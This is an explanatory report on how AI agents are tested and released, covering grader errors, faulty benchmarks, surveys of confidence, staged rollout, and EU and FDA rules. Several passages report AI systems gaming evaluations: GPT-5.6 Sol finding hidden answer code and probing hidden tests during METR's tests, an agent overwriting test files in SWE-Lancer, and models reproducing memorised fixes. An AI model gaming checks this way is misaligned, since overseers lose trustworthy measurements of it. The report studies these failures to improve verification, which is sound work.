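Suppose the retailer uses the same language model for the agent and the grader, and the model tends to treat the first kettle order in a search as the one the customer means. The agent refunds the $35 order. The grader picks the same order, compares the refund with it and finds that they match.

A grader like this may have done well on other kinds of failure during calibration. Suppose half of the agent's mistakes come from misreadings the grader shares, and it catches none of those but 80% of the rest. It then catches 40% of the agent's mistakes overall. If the agent is wrong in 5% of 60,000 runs, 1,800 wrong runs will pass, three times the 600 the retailer expects.

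Adding a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two graders each miss 20% of failures independently, and a run must pass both, only 4% of failures get through, or 120 in 60,000 runs. If they miss the same failures, 600 still get through. The second grader can also nearly double the false alarm rate, from 2% to almost 4%.

Language models share more mistakes than independent graders would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Such matches were more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A stronger grader may therefore miss fewer failures overall but share more of its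 remaining errors with a strong agent.

The evidence is mixed on whether buying the grader from another company solves this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, so agreement among eight of ten judges can be much weaker evidence than it appears. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, a different kind of automated judge. That study couldn't determine how much of this overlap came from shared training and how much from other causes, such as disagreement among the people who labelled the answers.

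A program that compares the refund with a correct answer staff wrote beforehand avoids this problem because it doesn't have to determine which kettle the customer meant.

### A grader with no say in the release

A grader can also detect a failure without affecting the result. Zhang and colleagues studied a coffee-ordering agent that belongs to their own company, Lumivate. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, two of which the release gate had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had not failed any of the conversations.

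The language model grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described problems with the cart or the order confirmation. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The scores had no effect, because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules.

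Many of the defects depended on earlier parts of the conversation. In one test, a customer with drinks in her cart mentions that she is allergic to dairy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge what the agent does next, a grader has to check whether the drinks already in her cart contain dairy.

The correction formula can't estimate the true failure rate when a gate never reports a failure, because with r = 0 it gives −f/(d − f), which is zero or negative whatever that rate is. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing categories and letting them fail a run. However, they haven't measured how many of the notes were false alarms, and a gate that acted on every note would have blocked more than half of the conversations. The results also come from a single system. The gate would probably do better on ordinary orders, because the test conversations deliberately included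 many difficult situations.

### Audits of faulty tests

Grading programs make mistakes too, and sometimes reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 software problems in which hidden tests check whether an agent's code is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

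In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct code that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description alone, a flawless engineer would score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%.

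OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so the models must have seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. Its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered, from the software's release notes, a setting that the hidden tests required.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, and then audited that benchmark as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher then examined these and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

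These faults made scores both too low and too high. Many tests again rejected correct work, but others checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix. The engineers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review found them in 4.1%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so at least 14 of those 80 points came from broken tasks.

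Some benchmarks reward agents that do nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In the original τ-bench, 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks were requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader passed these if the database was unchanged at the end, so an agent that returned empty replies scored 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

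The retailer's suite could easily have the same fault. If 60 of its 300 cases call for a refusal and the grader checks only that no refund was made, an agent that never replies scores 20%. A second check could require the agent to look up the order and explain why the policy doesn't allow a refund.

In SWE-Lancer, another benchmark of software work, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its random test inputs were too similar. OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, instead underestimated agents. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section and lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 points.

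Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. The new score reflects both changes, so it's unclear how much of the 53-point gain was due to the grader.

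A company will probably investigate a score of 42% but has little reason to investigate one of 98%. Faults that inflate scores may therefore survive longer than faults that lower them.

### How a scoring rule changes the result

Sometimes everyone agrees on what the agent did but not on how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

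GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
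|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

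The same choice could determine whether the retailer releases its agent. Suppose its engineers accidentally leave the expected results in the test database, and the agent copies them in 10 of the 300 cases. Of the other 290, it passes 285 and fails five. Its score is 95% if the copied runs count as failures, and 98.3% if the retailer either discards them or counts them as successes. If release requires a score of 98%, the agent falls short only when the copied runs count as failures. The retailer would learn more by removing the expected results and running those ten cases again.

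## Why confidence can rise while failures continue

The retailer's release manager could have three good reasons to trust the refund agent more in September than in June. The agent may have improved, its tests may have improved, or she may have been too pessimistic in June.

To find out whether the agent has improved, staff can check a random sample of conversations from each month in the same way and compare the failure rates. To compare the tests, engineers can build 20 faults into the agent, chosen by someone who has seen neither suite, and count how many the June suite and the September suite catch. To find out whether she was too pessimistic, the manager can compare her old forecast with the measured failure rate. If she expected the agent to fail in 2% of conversations and a check of 5,000 June conversations finds 50 failures, the true rate was about 1%. She should then trust the agent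 more, even if it hasn't changed since.

All three reasons are plausible for companies in general. For instance, Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models break far fewer rules than older ones. Companies may also have started out too pessimistic. Lichtenberg reported full trust of 6% in December 2025, but whether that was too low depends on how many companies had agents that could run core business processes safely, which a survey about trust can't show. VentureBeat's surveys, in which full trust in automated tests rose between June and July 2026, didn't measure failure rates or test quality either.

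Confidence can also rise at a company where nothing has improved.

### Failures that nobody sees

Suppose the refund agent fails in 600 of its 60,000 conversations a month, or 1%. Many customers, like the woman with the two kettles, don't notice the mistake, and staff can't trace every complaint to its cause. If customers report and staff trace 5% of the failures, the release manager hears about 30 a month. She divides 30 by 60,000 and gets a failure rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate.

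Waiting for more data doesn't help. Her estimate becomes more precise every month, but it stays just as wrong.

| Months since release | Failures she hears about | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.05% | 0.032% to 0.068% | 1% |
| 3 | 90 | 0.05% | 0.040% to 0.060% | 1% |
| 12 | 360 | 0.05% | 0.045% to 0.055% | 1% |

If p is the true failure rate and q is the share of failures that customers report and staff trace, the manager sees a rate of p × q. A visible rate of 0.05% could come from an agent that fails 1% of the time with 5% of failures traced, or from one that fails 0.1% of the time with half of them traced. To calculate p, she needs to estimate q from another source, such as a random sample of conversations that staff check in full.

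Missing reports can raise the manager's confidence even if she starts with the right answer. Suppose she correctly expects a 1% failure rate at release, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen 10 failures in 1,000 conversations. In the first month, 30 failures are reported in 60,000 conversations. If she treats those reports as complete, her new estimate is (10 + 30)/(1,000 + 60,000), or about 0.07%. A manager who holds the same belief more firmly, as if she had seen 600 failures in 60,000 conversations, estimates 0.53% after one month and 0.12% after a year. Both estimates eventually approach the reported rate of 0.05%. The managers' confidence rises quickly at first and then levels off, so missing reports explain a rise in the first months after a release better than one that continues for years.

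Many companies do seem to learn about problems from customer complaints. *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) describes a survey of 260 "builders" (engineers and architects) and leaders (directors up to top executives) at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Among the builders, 52% said they find out about problems from customer complaints and 42% through manual work by engineers. Both were more common than any automated detection. Monte Carlo sells software for monitoring data and AI systems, and the article ends by recommending investment in such monitoring. The survey also can't show how many failures lead to no complaint.

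As staff come to trust the agent, they may trace a smaller share of its failures. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A person may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow the system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a customer might write that her refund was $15 short, and a support worker might close the complaint after seeing the agent's note that the refund matches the order.

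Suppose 60 of the 600 failures lead to complaints, and staff trace half of those complaints to the agent. If staff side with the agent more often as their trust grows, and trace only a quarter of the complaints to it, the manager will hear about 15 failures instead of 30. She will think the failure rate has halved and may trust the agent even more.

### Lucky and unlucky companies

Chance can make some companies more confident than others even when their agents are equally good. If failures occur independently and a company sees an average of λ a year, the chance that it sees none in a given year is e^(−λ). With an average of 0.69, about 50 of 100 identical companies would see no failures in a year, and their managers might conclude that their testing works. This fits VentureBeat's finding that full trust rose mainly among companies without an escaped failure.

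But luck alone shouldn't make companies more confident on average. Suppose all 100 managers correctly expect 0.69 failures a year at the start and notice every failure. After a year, each one's new expectation is the average of her old expectation and the number of failures she saw.

| Failures seen in the year | Share of companies | New expectation for next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.35 |
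| 1 | 35% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.35 |
| 3 or more | 3% | 1.85 or more |

Half of the managers become more confident and the other half become less confident. Managers whose companies had several failures lose more confidence, and the average expectation stays at 0.69 failures. It would also stay there under any other weighting of old expectations and new evidence, because the average number of failures seen is also 0.69.

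The balance disappears if companies see only some of their failures. Suppose the average of 0.69 visible failures a year is 5% of the total, so the true average is about 14. Managers who correctly expect 14 at the start but assume they see every failure will lower their expectation to about 7 on average. Even an unlucky manager who sees three failures becomes more confident.

Companies that drop out can have a similar effect. If half of the 50 companies that saw a failure shut down their agents, 75 companies still have agents, and two thirds of them have never seen a failure. A survey of those 75 would find higher average confidence than a year earlier, even though no agent has improved.

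Luck can also raise the share of people with full trust while average trust stays the same. For example, managers might fully trust their testing only if they expect fewer than 0.5 failures a year. If they all expect 0.69 at the start, none of them has full trust. A year later, half of them have had good luck and expect fewer than 0.5, so they have full trust. The share with very little trust should also rise, so a survey could detect this pattern by asking about both extremes. VentureBeat's question identified only full trust.

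### Trust in a gate because it exists

People may also trust a check because their company has one, without knowing how often it works. In July 2026, the research firm Sapio surveyed 700 technology professionals in five countries for Harness' *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (DLC is short for "development lifecycle"). They worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already running agents, although a quarter of these organisations had them only in pilots or proofs of concept. While 74% of respondents were confident that their testing would catch a failure that affects production, only 19% had a gate that automatically blocks every bad release.

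Harness sells software for testing and releasing code. In July 2026, it announced tools for evaluating agents and setting quality gates, so it benefits if companies decide they need a stricter gate.

The two percentages contradict each other less than they seem to, because a company's tests may catch a fault and a manager may then stop the release without an automatic gate. Among organisations that move agent changes into production, 30% used an automated scorecard and 28% had a person apply the same checklist every time. Some of these companies may have good reason to be confident. The other 42% had no fixed standard, and either reviewed changes case by case or had no formal process.

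Respondents' confidence in their tests had little or no connection with whether they had the strictest gate, the automatic one. Harness reports that roughly 80% of the confident respondents lacked it, so about 20% had it. Since 19% of all respondents had it, the share among the others must have been about 16%. The 4-point difference is smaller than its margin of error of about 6 points.

Harness thinks the most likely explanation is that people feel confident when any control exists, such as a dashboard or a script someone wrote once, even if it wouldn't catch the failure in question. Its security results fit this explanation. Three quarters of respondents said their agents were secure from end to end, but 88% of that group had at least one security event involving an agent in the past 12 months, compared with 87% of all respondents. These figures count companies rather than events, so the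 confident companies could still have had fewer or milder events.

In another part of the survey, 77% of respondents were confident that they had a complete list of the agents and models running in their organisation. By Harness's figures, about 47% of these respondents had software that searches for unlisted agents, compared with about 35% of the rest. Here, confident respondents did have the right tool more often, but more than half of them still lacked it.

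In Harness' *Organizations Are Confident Their Agents Are Behaving. But They Can't Check*, head of research Keith Mann suggests asking when a gate last blocked a release. He writes that a gate "that has never blocked anything is either perfect or not a gate". It is also possible that no bad version has reached it yet. If one version in ten is bad and a good gate stops 80% of bad versions, the gate has a 0.92²⁰, or about 19%, chance of blocking nothing in 20 releases. After 50 releases the chance is under 2%, and the release manager should suspect that the gate doesn't work. She could find out sooner by submitting a version with a known fault.

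### Executives and the people who do the testing

In many companies, the people who decide whether to use an agent don't deal with its failures. Tricentis' *2026 Quality Transformation Report* (2026) is based on an April 2026 survey by the polling firm Censuswide of 2,501 senior IT decision-makers, investors and testing professionals in six countries. Of the chief executives, 81% had high trust in the AI-driven systems, data and automation tools that inform their organisation's software delivery decisions. The figure was 56% among professionals who test software (quality assurance, or QA) and those who release and run it (DevOps). *New report* (Welsh, 2026), an article on the Tricentis website, gives 50% for QA directors.

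Tricentis sells testing software and presents its own platform as a way to manage agents safely. It doesn't publish how many chief executives were in the sample, but even with only 100, a 25-point gap would be much larger than chance would normally produce.

Another of Welsh's comparisons exaggerates the gap. She contrasts the 93% of top executives who are confident that their testing covers the most critical risks with the 30% of QA and DevOps leaders who are uncertain or not confident. The other 70% are confident, so the gap is 23 percentage points.

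Monte Carlo's survey shows a smaller difference. 58% of the leaders and 46% of the builders said their organisation had documented and agreed criteria for when an agent is ready for real use. If the 260 respondents were split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on this 12-point gap would also be about 12 points. Among heads of engineering and more senior leaders, 82% said they had clear authority to intervene when an agent misbehaves, but half had already discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about. A leader can have the authority to stop an agent without knowing everything it does, so this isn't quite the paradox Sekuj calls it.

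Confidence also rose with seniority in a survey by Sinch, which sells messaging, voice and email services to businesses. In *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026), Sinch reports that 60% of top executives were "very confident" that their organisation was ready for agents that communicate with customers on their own, compared with 49% of vice-presidents and 43% of directors and managers. Sinch concludes that people become more confident the further they are from the consequences of failure.

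Sinch's other results don't fit that conclusion as neatly. Leaders in technical jobs, such as engineering and security, were more likely than business leaders to report that their company had withdrawn an agent (78% compared with 69%) and to be very confident (54% compared with 43%). Sinch suggests that seeing how an agent works can make people more confident even when they also see more failures. However, only 38% of chief information security officers, technical leaders who have to explain leaks of customer data, were very confident. People's responsibilities may therefore matter as much as how close they are to the technology.

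Executives may also know things that testers don't, such as plans for new staff or better tools. Or they may be more optimistic because they chose the project and have told others it will succeed. A survey that measures only confidence can't distinguish these explanations from the effect of executives' distance from the work.

Distance also explains differences between people better than changes over time. Executives were presumably about as far from the support desk in June as in July. Distance could cause a general rise in confidence only if decisions moved to more senior people, or if companies removed staff who used to see failures and report them upwards.

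Confidence has also fallen in some surveys. Tricentis found that 34% of respondents in 2026 had high confidence in agents that make release decisions, down from 48% in 2025. Welsh attributes the drop to organisations discovering how much oversight agents need once they moved from pilots to production. If she is right, experience lowered trust at these companies, whereas it raises the trust of the release manager who hears about only 30 of her 600 failures. This could be because a company notices right away when it struggles to audit an agent, but may never notice a wrong refund.

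### Why mature companies withdrew agents more often

Sinch also found that companies with better safeguards were more likely to have withdrawn an agent. In January 2026, it surveyed 2,527 people at director level or above, all at organisations that have at least 1,000 employees and use or plan to use AI to communicate with customers. An independent panel company recruited them, according to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026).

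In Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), 74% of respondents whose organisations had deployed agents said they had withdrawn one because of a "governance failure", such as a leak of personal data, an invented answer, or a missing record of what the agent did. The figure was 81% among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature. Because the 74% includes these organisations, the figure for the rest must be below 74%.

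Sinch's explanation is that mature companies notice failures that others miss. If so, a company that has not withdrawn any agents may have worse monitoring, and its managers may be confident because they don't see the failures. In the refund example, too, better tracing would raise the number of known failures without any change in the agent.

As with VentureBeat's July results, the difference could also come from the number of agents each company runs. If each agent has a 50% chance of being withdrawn at some point, 81% of companies in a group split equally between those with two agents and those with three would report a withdrawal. This matches the figure for mature companies, and it would hold even if they detected failures no better than anyone else. Sinch's data partly support this explanation. In financial services, each step up in the maturity of safeguards made an organisation twice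 as likely to be at the most advanced level of deployment. But only 69% of financial companies reported a withdrawal, which is below average, so wider deployment doesn't always mean more withdrawals.

The question covered agents that companies had "ever" withdrawn, so companies that started earlier had more time for something to go wrong and to develop safeguards. Some may have built strong safeguards because an agent had failed. Others may have stricter rules for shutting agents down, which would lead them to withdraw agents more often for the same number of failures. A company that keeps a faulty agent running counts as having had no withdrawal.

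Sinch has drawn two conclusions from the 81% that are hard to reconcile. Its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, said in ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would withdraw fewer agents. He also said that their higher rate reflects better monitoring and control. If the second is true, the 81% isn't evidence against governance, because good governance would produce more withdrawals. Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) argues that companies' communications infrastructure should provide many of the safety systems that engineers now build themselves, and Sinch sells such infrastructure.

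A researcher could test whether better detection explains the difference by having the same outside team check 1,000 random conversations at each company. If mature companies had fewer failures in those conversations but already knew about a larger share of them, that would support Sinch's explanation. Counting withdrawals per agent and per year would also remove much of the effect of running more agents for longer.

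Confidence had little connection with withdrawing an agent. Some 90% of respondents said they were somewhat or very confident in their organisation's readiness, and 75% of that group had withdrawn an agent, compared with 74% of all respondents.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People can misjudge how well AI works even when they use it themselves. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. After the study, the programmers estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

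Software developers in one study expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had reduced the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The programmers recorded their own working times, so they knew how long each task took, but nobody could see how long it would have taken without AI. The release manager is missing different information. She sees the agent's answers but often doesn't know which ones are wrong.

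The 2025 result is now dated because the programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than today's models. In a follow-up that METR (2026) started in August 2025, 57 programmers, including ten from the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The table gives each result as the time needed with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it.

| | Minutes with AI | Confidence interval |
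|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, forecast | 76 | |
| Early 2025, estimate afterwards | 80 | |
| Early 2025, measured | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 96 | 85 to 109 |

Both of the later intervals include 100 minutes, so the results are compatible with no effect. The true time savings were probably larger than the table suggests. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those METR asked had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) fills in the missing tasks and programmers using assumptions chosen to favour AI, and reaches a time saving of 20%.

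METR thinks programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup. The belief that AI saves time may therefore have become true after people already held it. Companies that trust their agents without good evidence could also turn out to be right by luck if the agents improve.

A programmer may also feel faster because a colleague does the extra work of fixing the code later, which the programmer may never see. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that analyses how software teams work. By May 2026, individual programmers were still producing more, but the time spent reviewing code, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output. The review's summary may not be fully reliable,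 because it also says that METR's estimate for the original programmers barely changed, when it went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR worded the question. METR expected this gap because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

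METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least ten times on two or more questions about value. It could examine published work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group. METR suspects that knowing about the 2025 trial led them to lower their estimates to something closer to the truth. But they may have lowered them too far, or AI may have helped less with their work.

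## Passing as the end of verification or the start of monitoring

A release manager who can't rely on her own impression of the refund agent needs a procedure for finding out how well it works. The main choice is what to do after the agent passes its tests. The retailer can consider the question settled until engineers change the agent, which is one-time verification, or it can start using the agent on a small scale and measure how often it fails, which is continued verification.

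### Two decision procedures

With one-time verification, the retailer follows three steps:

1. Run the 300 test cases on the new version.
2. If it scores below 98%, fix it and return to step 1. Otherwise, release it to all customers.
3. Leave it in use until engineers produce another version.

Continued verification has the same test suite and the same gate, but more steps afterwards:

1. Run the 300 cases, and fix the version if it scores below 98%.
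2. If it passes, write down the failure rate to expect in production and release the version for limited use.
3. Check live conversations and compare the failures with the prediction.
4. Extend the agent's use if the prediction holds. Restrict or withdraw the agent if it fails more often.
5. Keep checking for as long as the agent is in use, and return to step 1 when the model, the tools or the returns policy changes.

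The refund agent passed all 300 test cases, so by the rule of three its failure rate should be at most 1%. The manager writes this down as her prediction, and staff check it against the first 3,000 live conversations. Under one-time verification, nobody would check those conversations, so she would not learn how accurate the prediction was. At a rate of 1%, staff would find about 30 failures. If they find 45, the prediction was too optimistic, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would do that badly in fewer than one in 100 such trials. If they find 12, the rate is about 0.4% and very likely below 0.65%, which 300 test cases could not have shown.

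| | One-time verification | Continued verification |
|---|---|---|
| What the score means | The version is good enough for all customers | The version is good enough for limited use, with a predicted failure rate |
| Who can stop the agent | Whoever controls releases, usually after a crash or complaints | A named person on duty, and software when the agent reaches a preset limit |
| What triggers retesting | A new version | A new version, a change in the model, tools, policy or customers, or more failures than predicted |
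| What counts as evidence | Test results | Test results and checked live conversations |
| When human review may be reduced | After the pass | After live results meet a condition set beforehand, for one type of action at a time |

VentureBeat's questions about releasing changes without human review don't show how many companies stop verifying a version after it passes internal tests. A company can still have people check live conversations after an automatic release, or stop checking once a manager has approved the version.

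### What one-time verification assumes

One-time verification is sound if the test cases resemble what customers ask, the grader marks wrong refunds as failures, and the agent, its tools and its customers stay the same.

The assumption that nothing changes becomes less plausible with time. Suppose that three things each have an independent 10% chance of changing every month: the model, a tool, and the retailer's policy or products. The chance that nothing changes in a given month is 0.9³, or about 73%. Over six months, it falls to 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%.

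This is less of a problem for some software. A company might run a downloaded model on its own servers, never update it, and use it only to copy dates and totals from one supplier's invoices. Because those invoices look much alike, a test on a few thousand old ones could remain a good guide to the model's accuracy until the supplier redesigns the form.

One-time verification is also reasonable when mistakes are cheap and easy to undo. Suppose an agent sorts 60,000 product reviews a month into categories and gets 1% wrong. If each of those 600 mistakes costs the retailer five cents, the total is $30 a month. That is about the cost of an hour of a person's time, so regular checking would cost more than it saved. If the agent made the same number of mistakes processing refunds, at $15 each, they would cost $9,000 a month.

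The assumption is less reliable for a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers. The provider can change the model, the servers or the default settings without the retailer doing anything, as when Anthropic's servers misdirected some requests in August 2025. Some providers let customers choose a fixed version, which prevents changes to the model itself. It would not have prevented the misdirected requests, because the fault was in the systems around the model. Providers also retire old versions, so the retailer has to switch eventually.

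Rerunning the 300 cases every night on the live service would reveal a change that breaks many kinds of request at once, and it takes little effort once the suite exists. It would not reveal a change in what customers ask.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Continued verification needs a way to start small, such as a staged release, in which a new version reaches more users only after it has done well with fewer. The table applies this to the refund agent, using example thresholds. A company with more to lose would set stricter ones.

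| Stage | What the agent does | Goes forward if | Goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied traffic | Proposes refunds for 3,000 requests that staff have already handled | At most 20 proposals are wrong, and none would pay a stranger | More than 40 are wrong, or any would pay a stranger; engineers fix the agent |
| Small share of users | Serves 5% of customers for 30 days; staff approve every refund | At most 20 of 3,000 conversations fail, and no refund would pay a stranger | More than 40 fail, or any refund would pay a stranger |
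| Wider use | Serves all customers for 30 days; staff approve every refund | At most 300 of 60,000 conversations fail, and no type of request fails more than 1% of the time | More than 1% fail in any week, any refund would pay a stranger, or the model changes |
| Less human review | Issues refunds of up to $50 alone; staff approve the rest and check 100 small ones a day | At most 45 of 9,000 checked refunds are wrong after 90 days; the limit then rises to $100 | More than 40 of the last 3,000 checked refunds are wrong, any refund pays a stranger, or the model changes |

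**Copied traffic.** Staff deal with customers as before. The agent receives a copy of each finished conversation and proposes a refund, which goes to the stand-in payment system, so no money moves. The requests are real and would sooner or later include a customer with two kettles. The agent's refund is compared with the staff member's, and a second person decides which was right when they differ. This means that an error goes unnoticed if the agent and the staff member choose the same wrong order.

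Like any replay of old conversations, this stage also can't show how the agent would conduct one itself.

The agent now talks to 5% of customers, or about 100 a day. The retailer should pick them at random, because employees or volunteers may describe their orders more clearly than other customers do and put up with more mistakes.

With 3,000 checked conversations, 20 failures or fewer are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and more than 40 are good evidence that it is above 1%. If there are 21 to 40 failures, the agent stays at its current stage and staff check more conversations. A single refund to a stranger returns the agent to an earlier stage, however well it does otherwise, because it may reveal a fault that could also expose a customer's address or order history.

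Opening the agent to all customers exposes it to situations that may not have come up in 100 conversations a day, such as a product recall or a payment system that slows down under heavy load. The added conversations also provide enough data to examine each type of request separately. An agent that fails 0.4% of the time overall could fail on 5% of requests about damaged gifts.

The manager first removes staff approval for small refunds, where a mistake costs least. Each day, staff still check 100 of these refunds after payment, because otherwise she could not discover that she had removed the approvals too early.

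A strict rule that every change sends the agent back to verification would waste effort on small corrections. Fixing a spelling mistake in the confirmation email, for example, would require another month of approving every refund. Regulators of medical devices have faced the same problem.

### Rules for checks after release

The EU AI Act requires a check before release and monitoring afterwards, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A refund agent would normally fall outside this group.

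The Act divides the monitoring between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The system's technical documentation includes a written monitoring plan.

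The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers their own duties. A company that uses a hiring system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This makes stopping the agent a legal duty, whereas one-time verification tends to leave the power to do so vague.

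The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties, including deployers' duty to monitor and suspend. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the main duties of providers and deployers start on 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

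The provider's monitoring duty is in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the duty's starting date. The duty probably has little practical effect so far, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check have not started to apply.

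The Act will cover a hiring system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the original Act would have made such a template binding.

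A pass under the AI Act covers a system only in the form that was assessed. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires a new conformity assessment, the Act's check before release, after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example that may require one. Replacing the language model inside a hiring agent could well count too. Systems that keep learning after release do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the original one.

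The Act allows something like a staged release. Providers may test many high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market, if they follow the Act's conditions and a testing plan.

In the US, manufacturers generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medical device that carries significant risk, and some later changes need a new application. A manufacturer that wants to retrain its software every few months could therefore have to apply repeatedly. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how manufacturers can include future changes in the original application.

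Under an earlier version of the FDA's guidance, a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes and the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and should assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need one.

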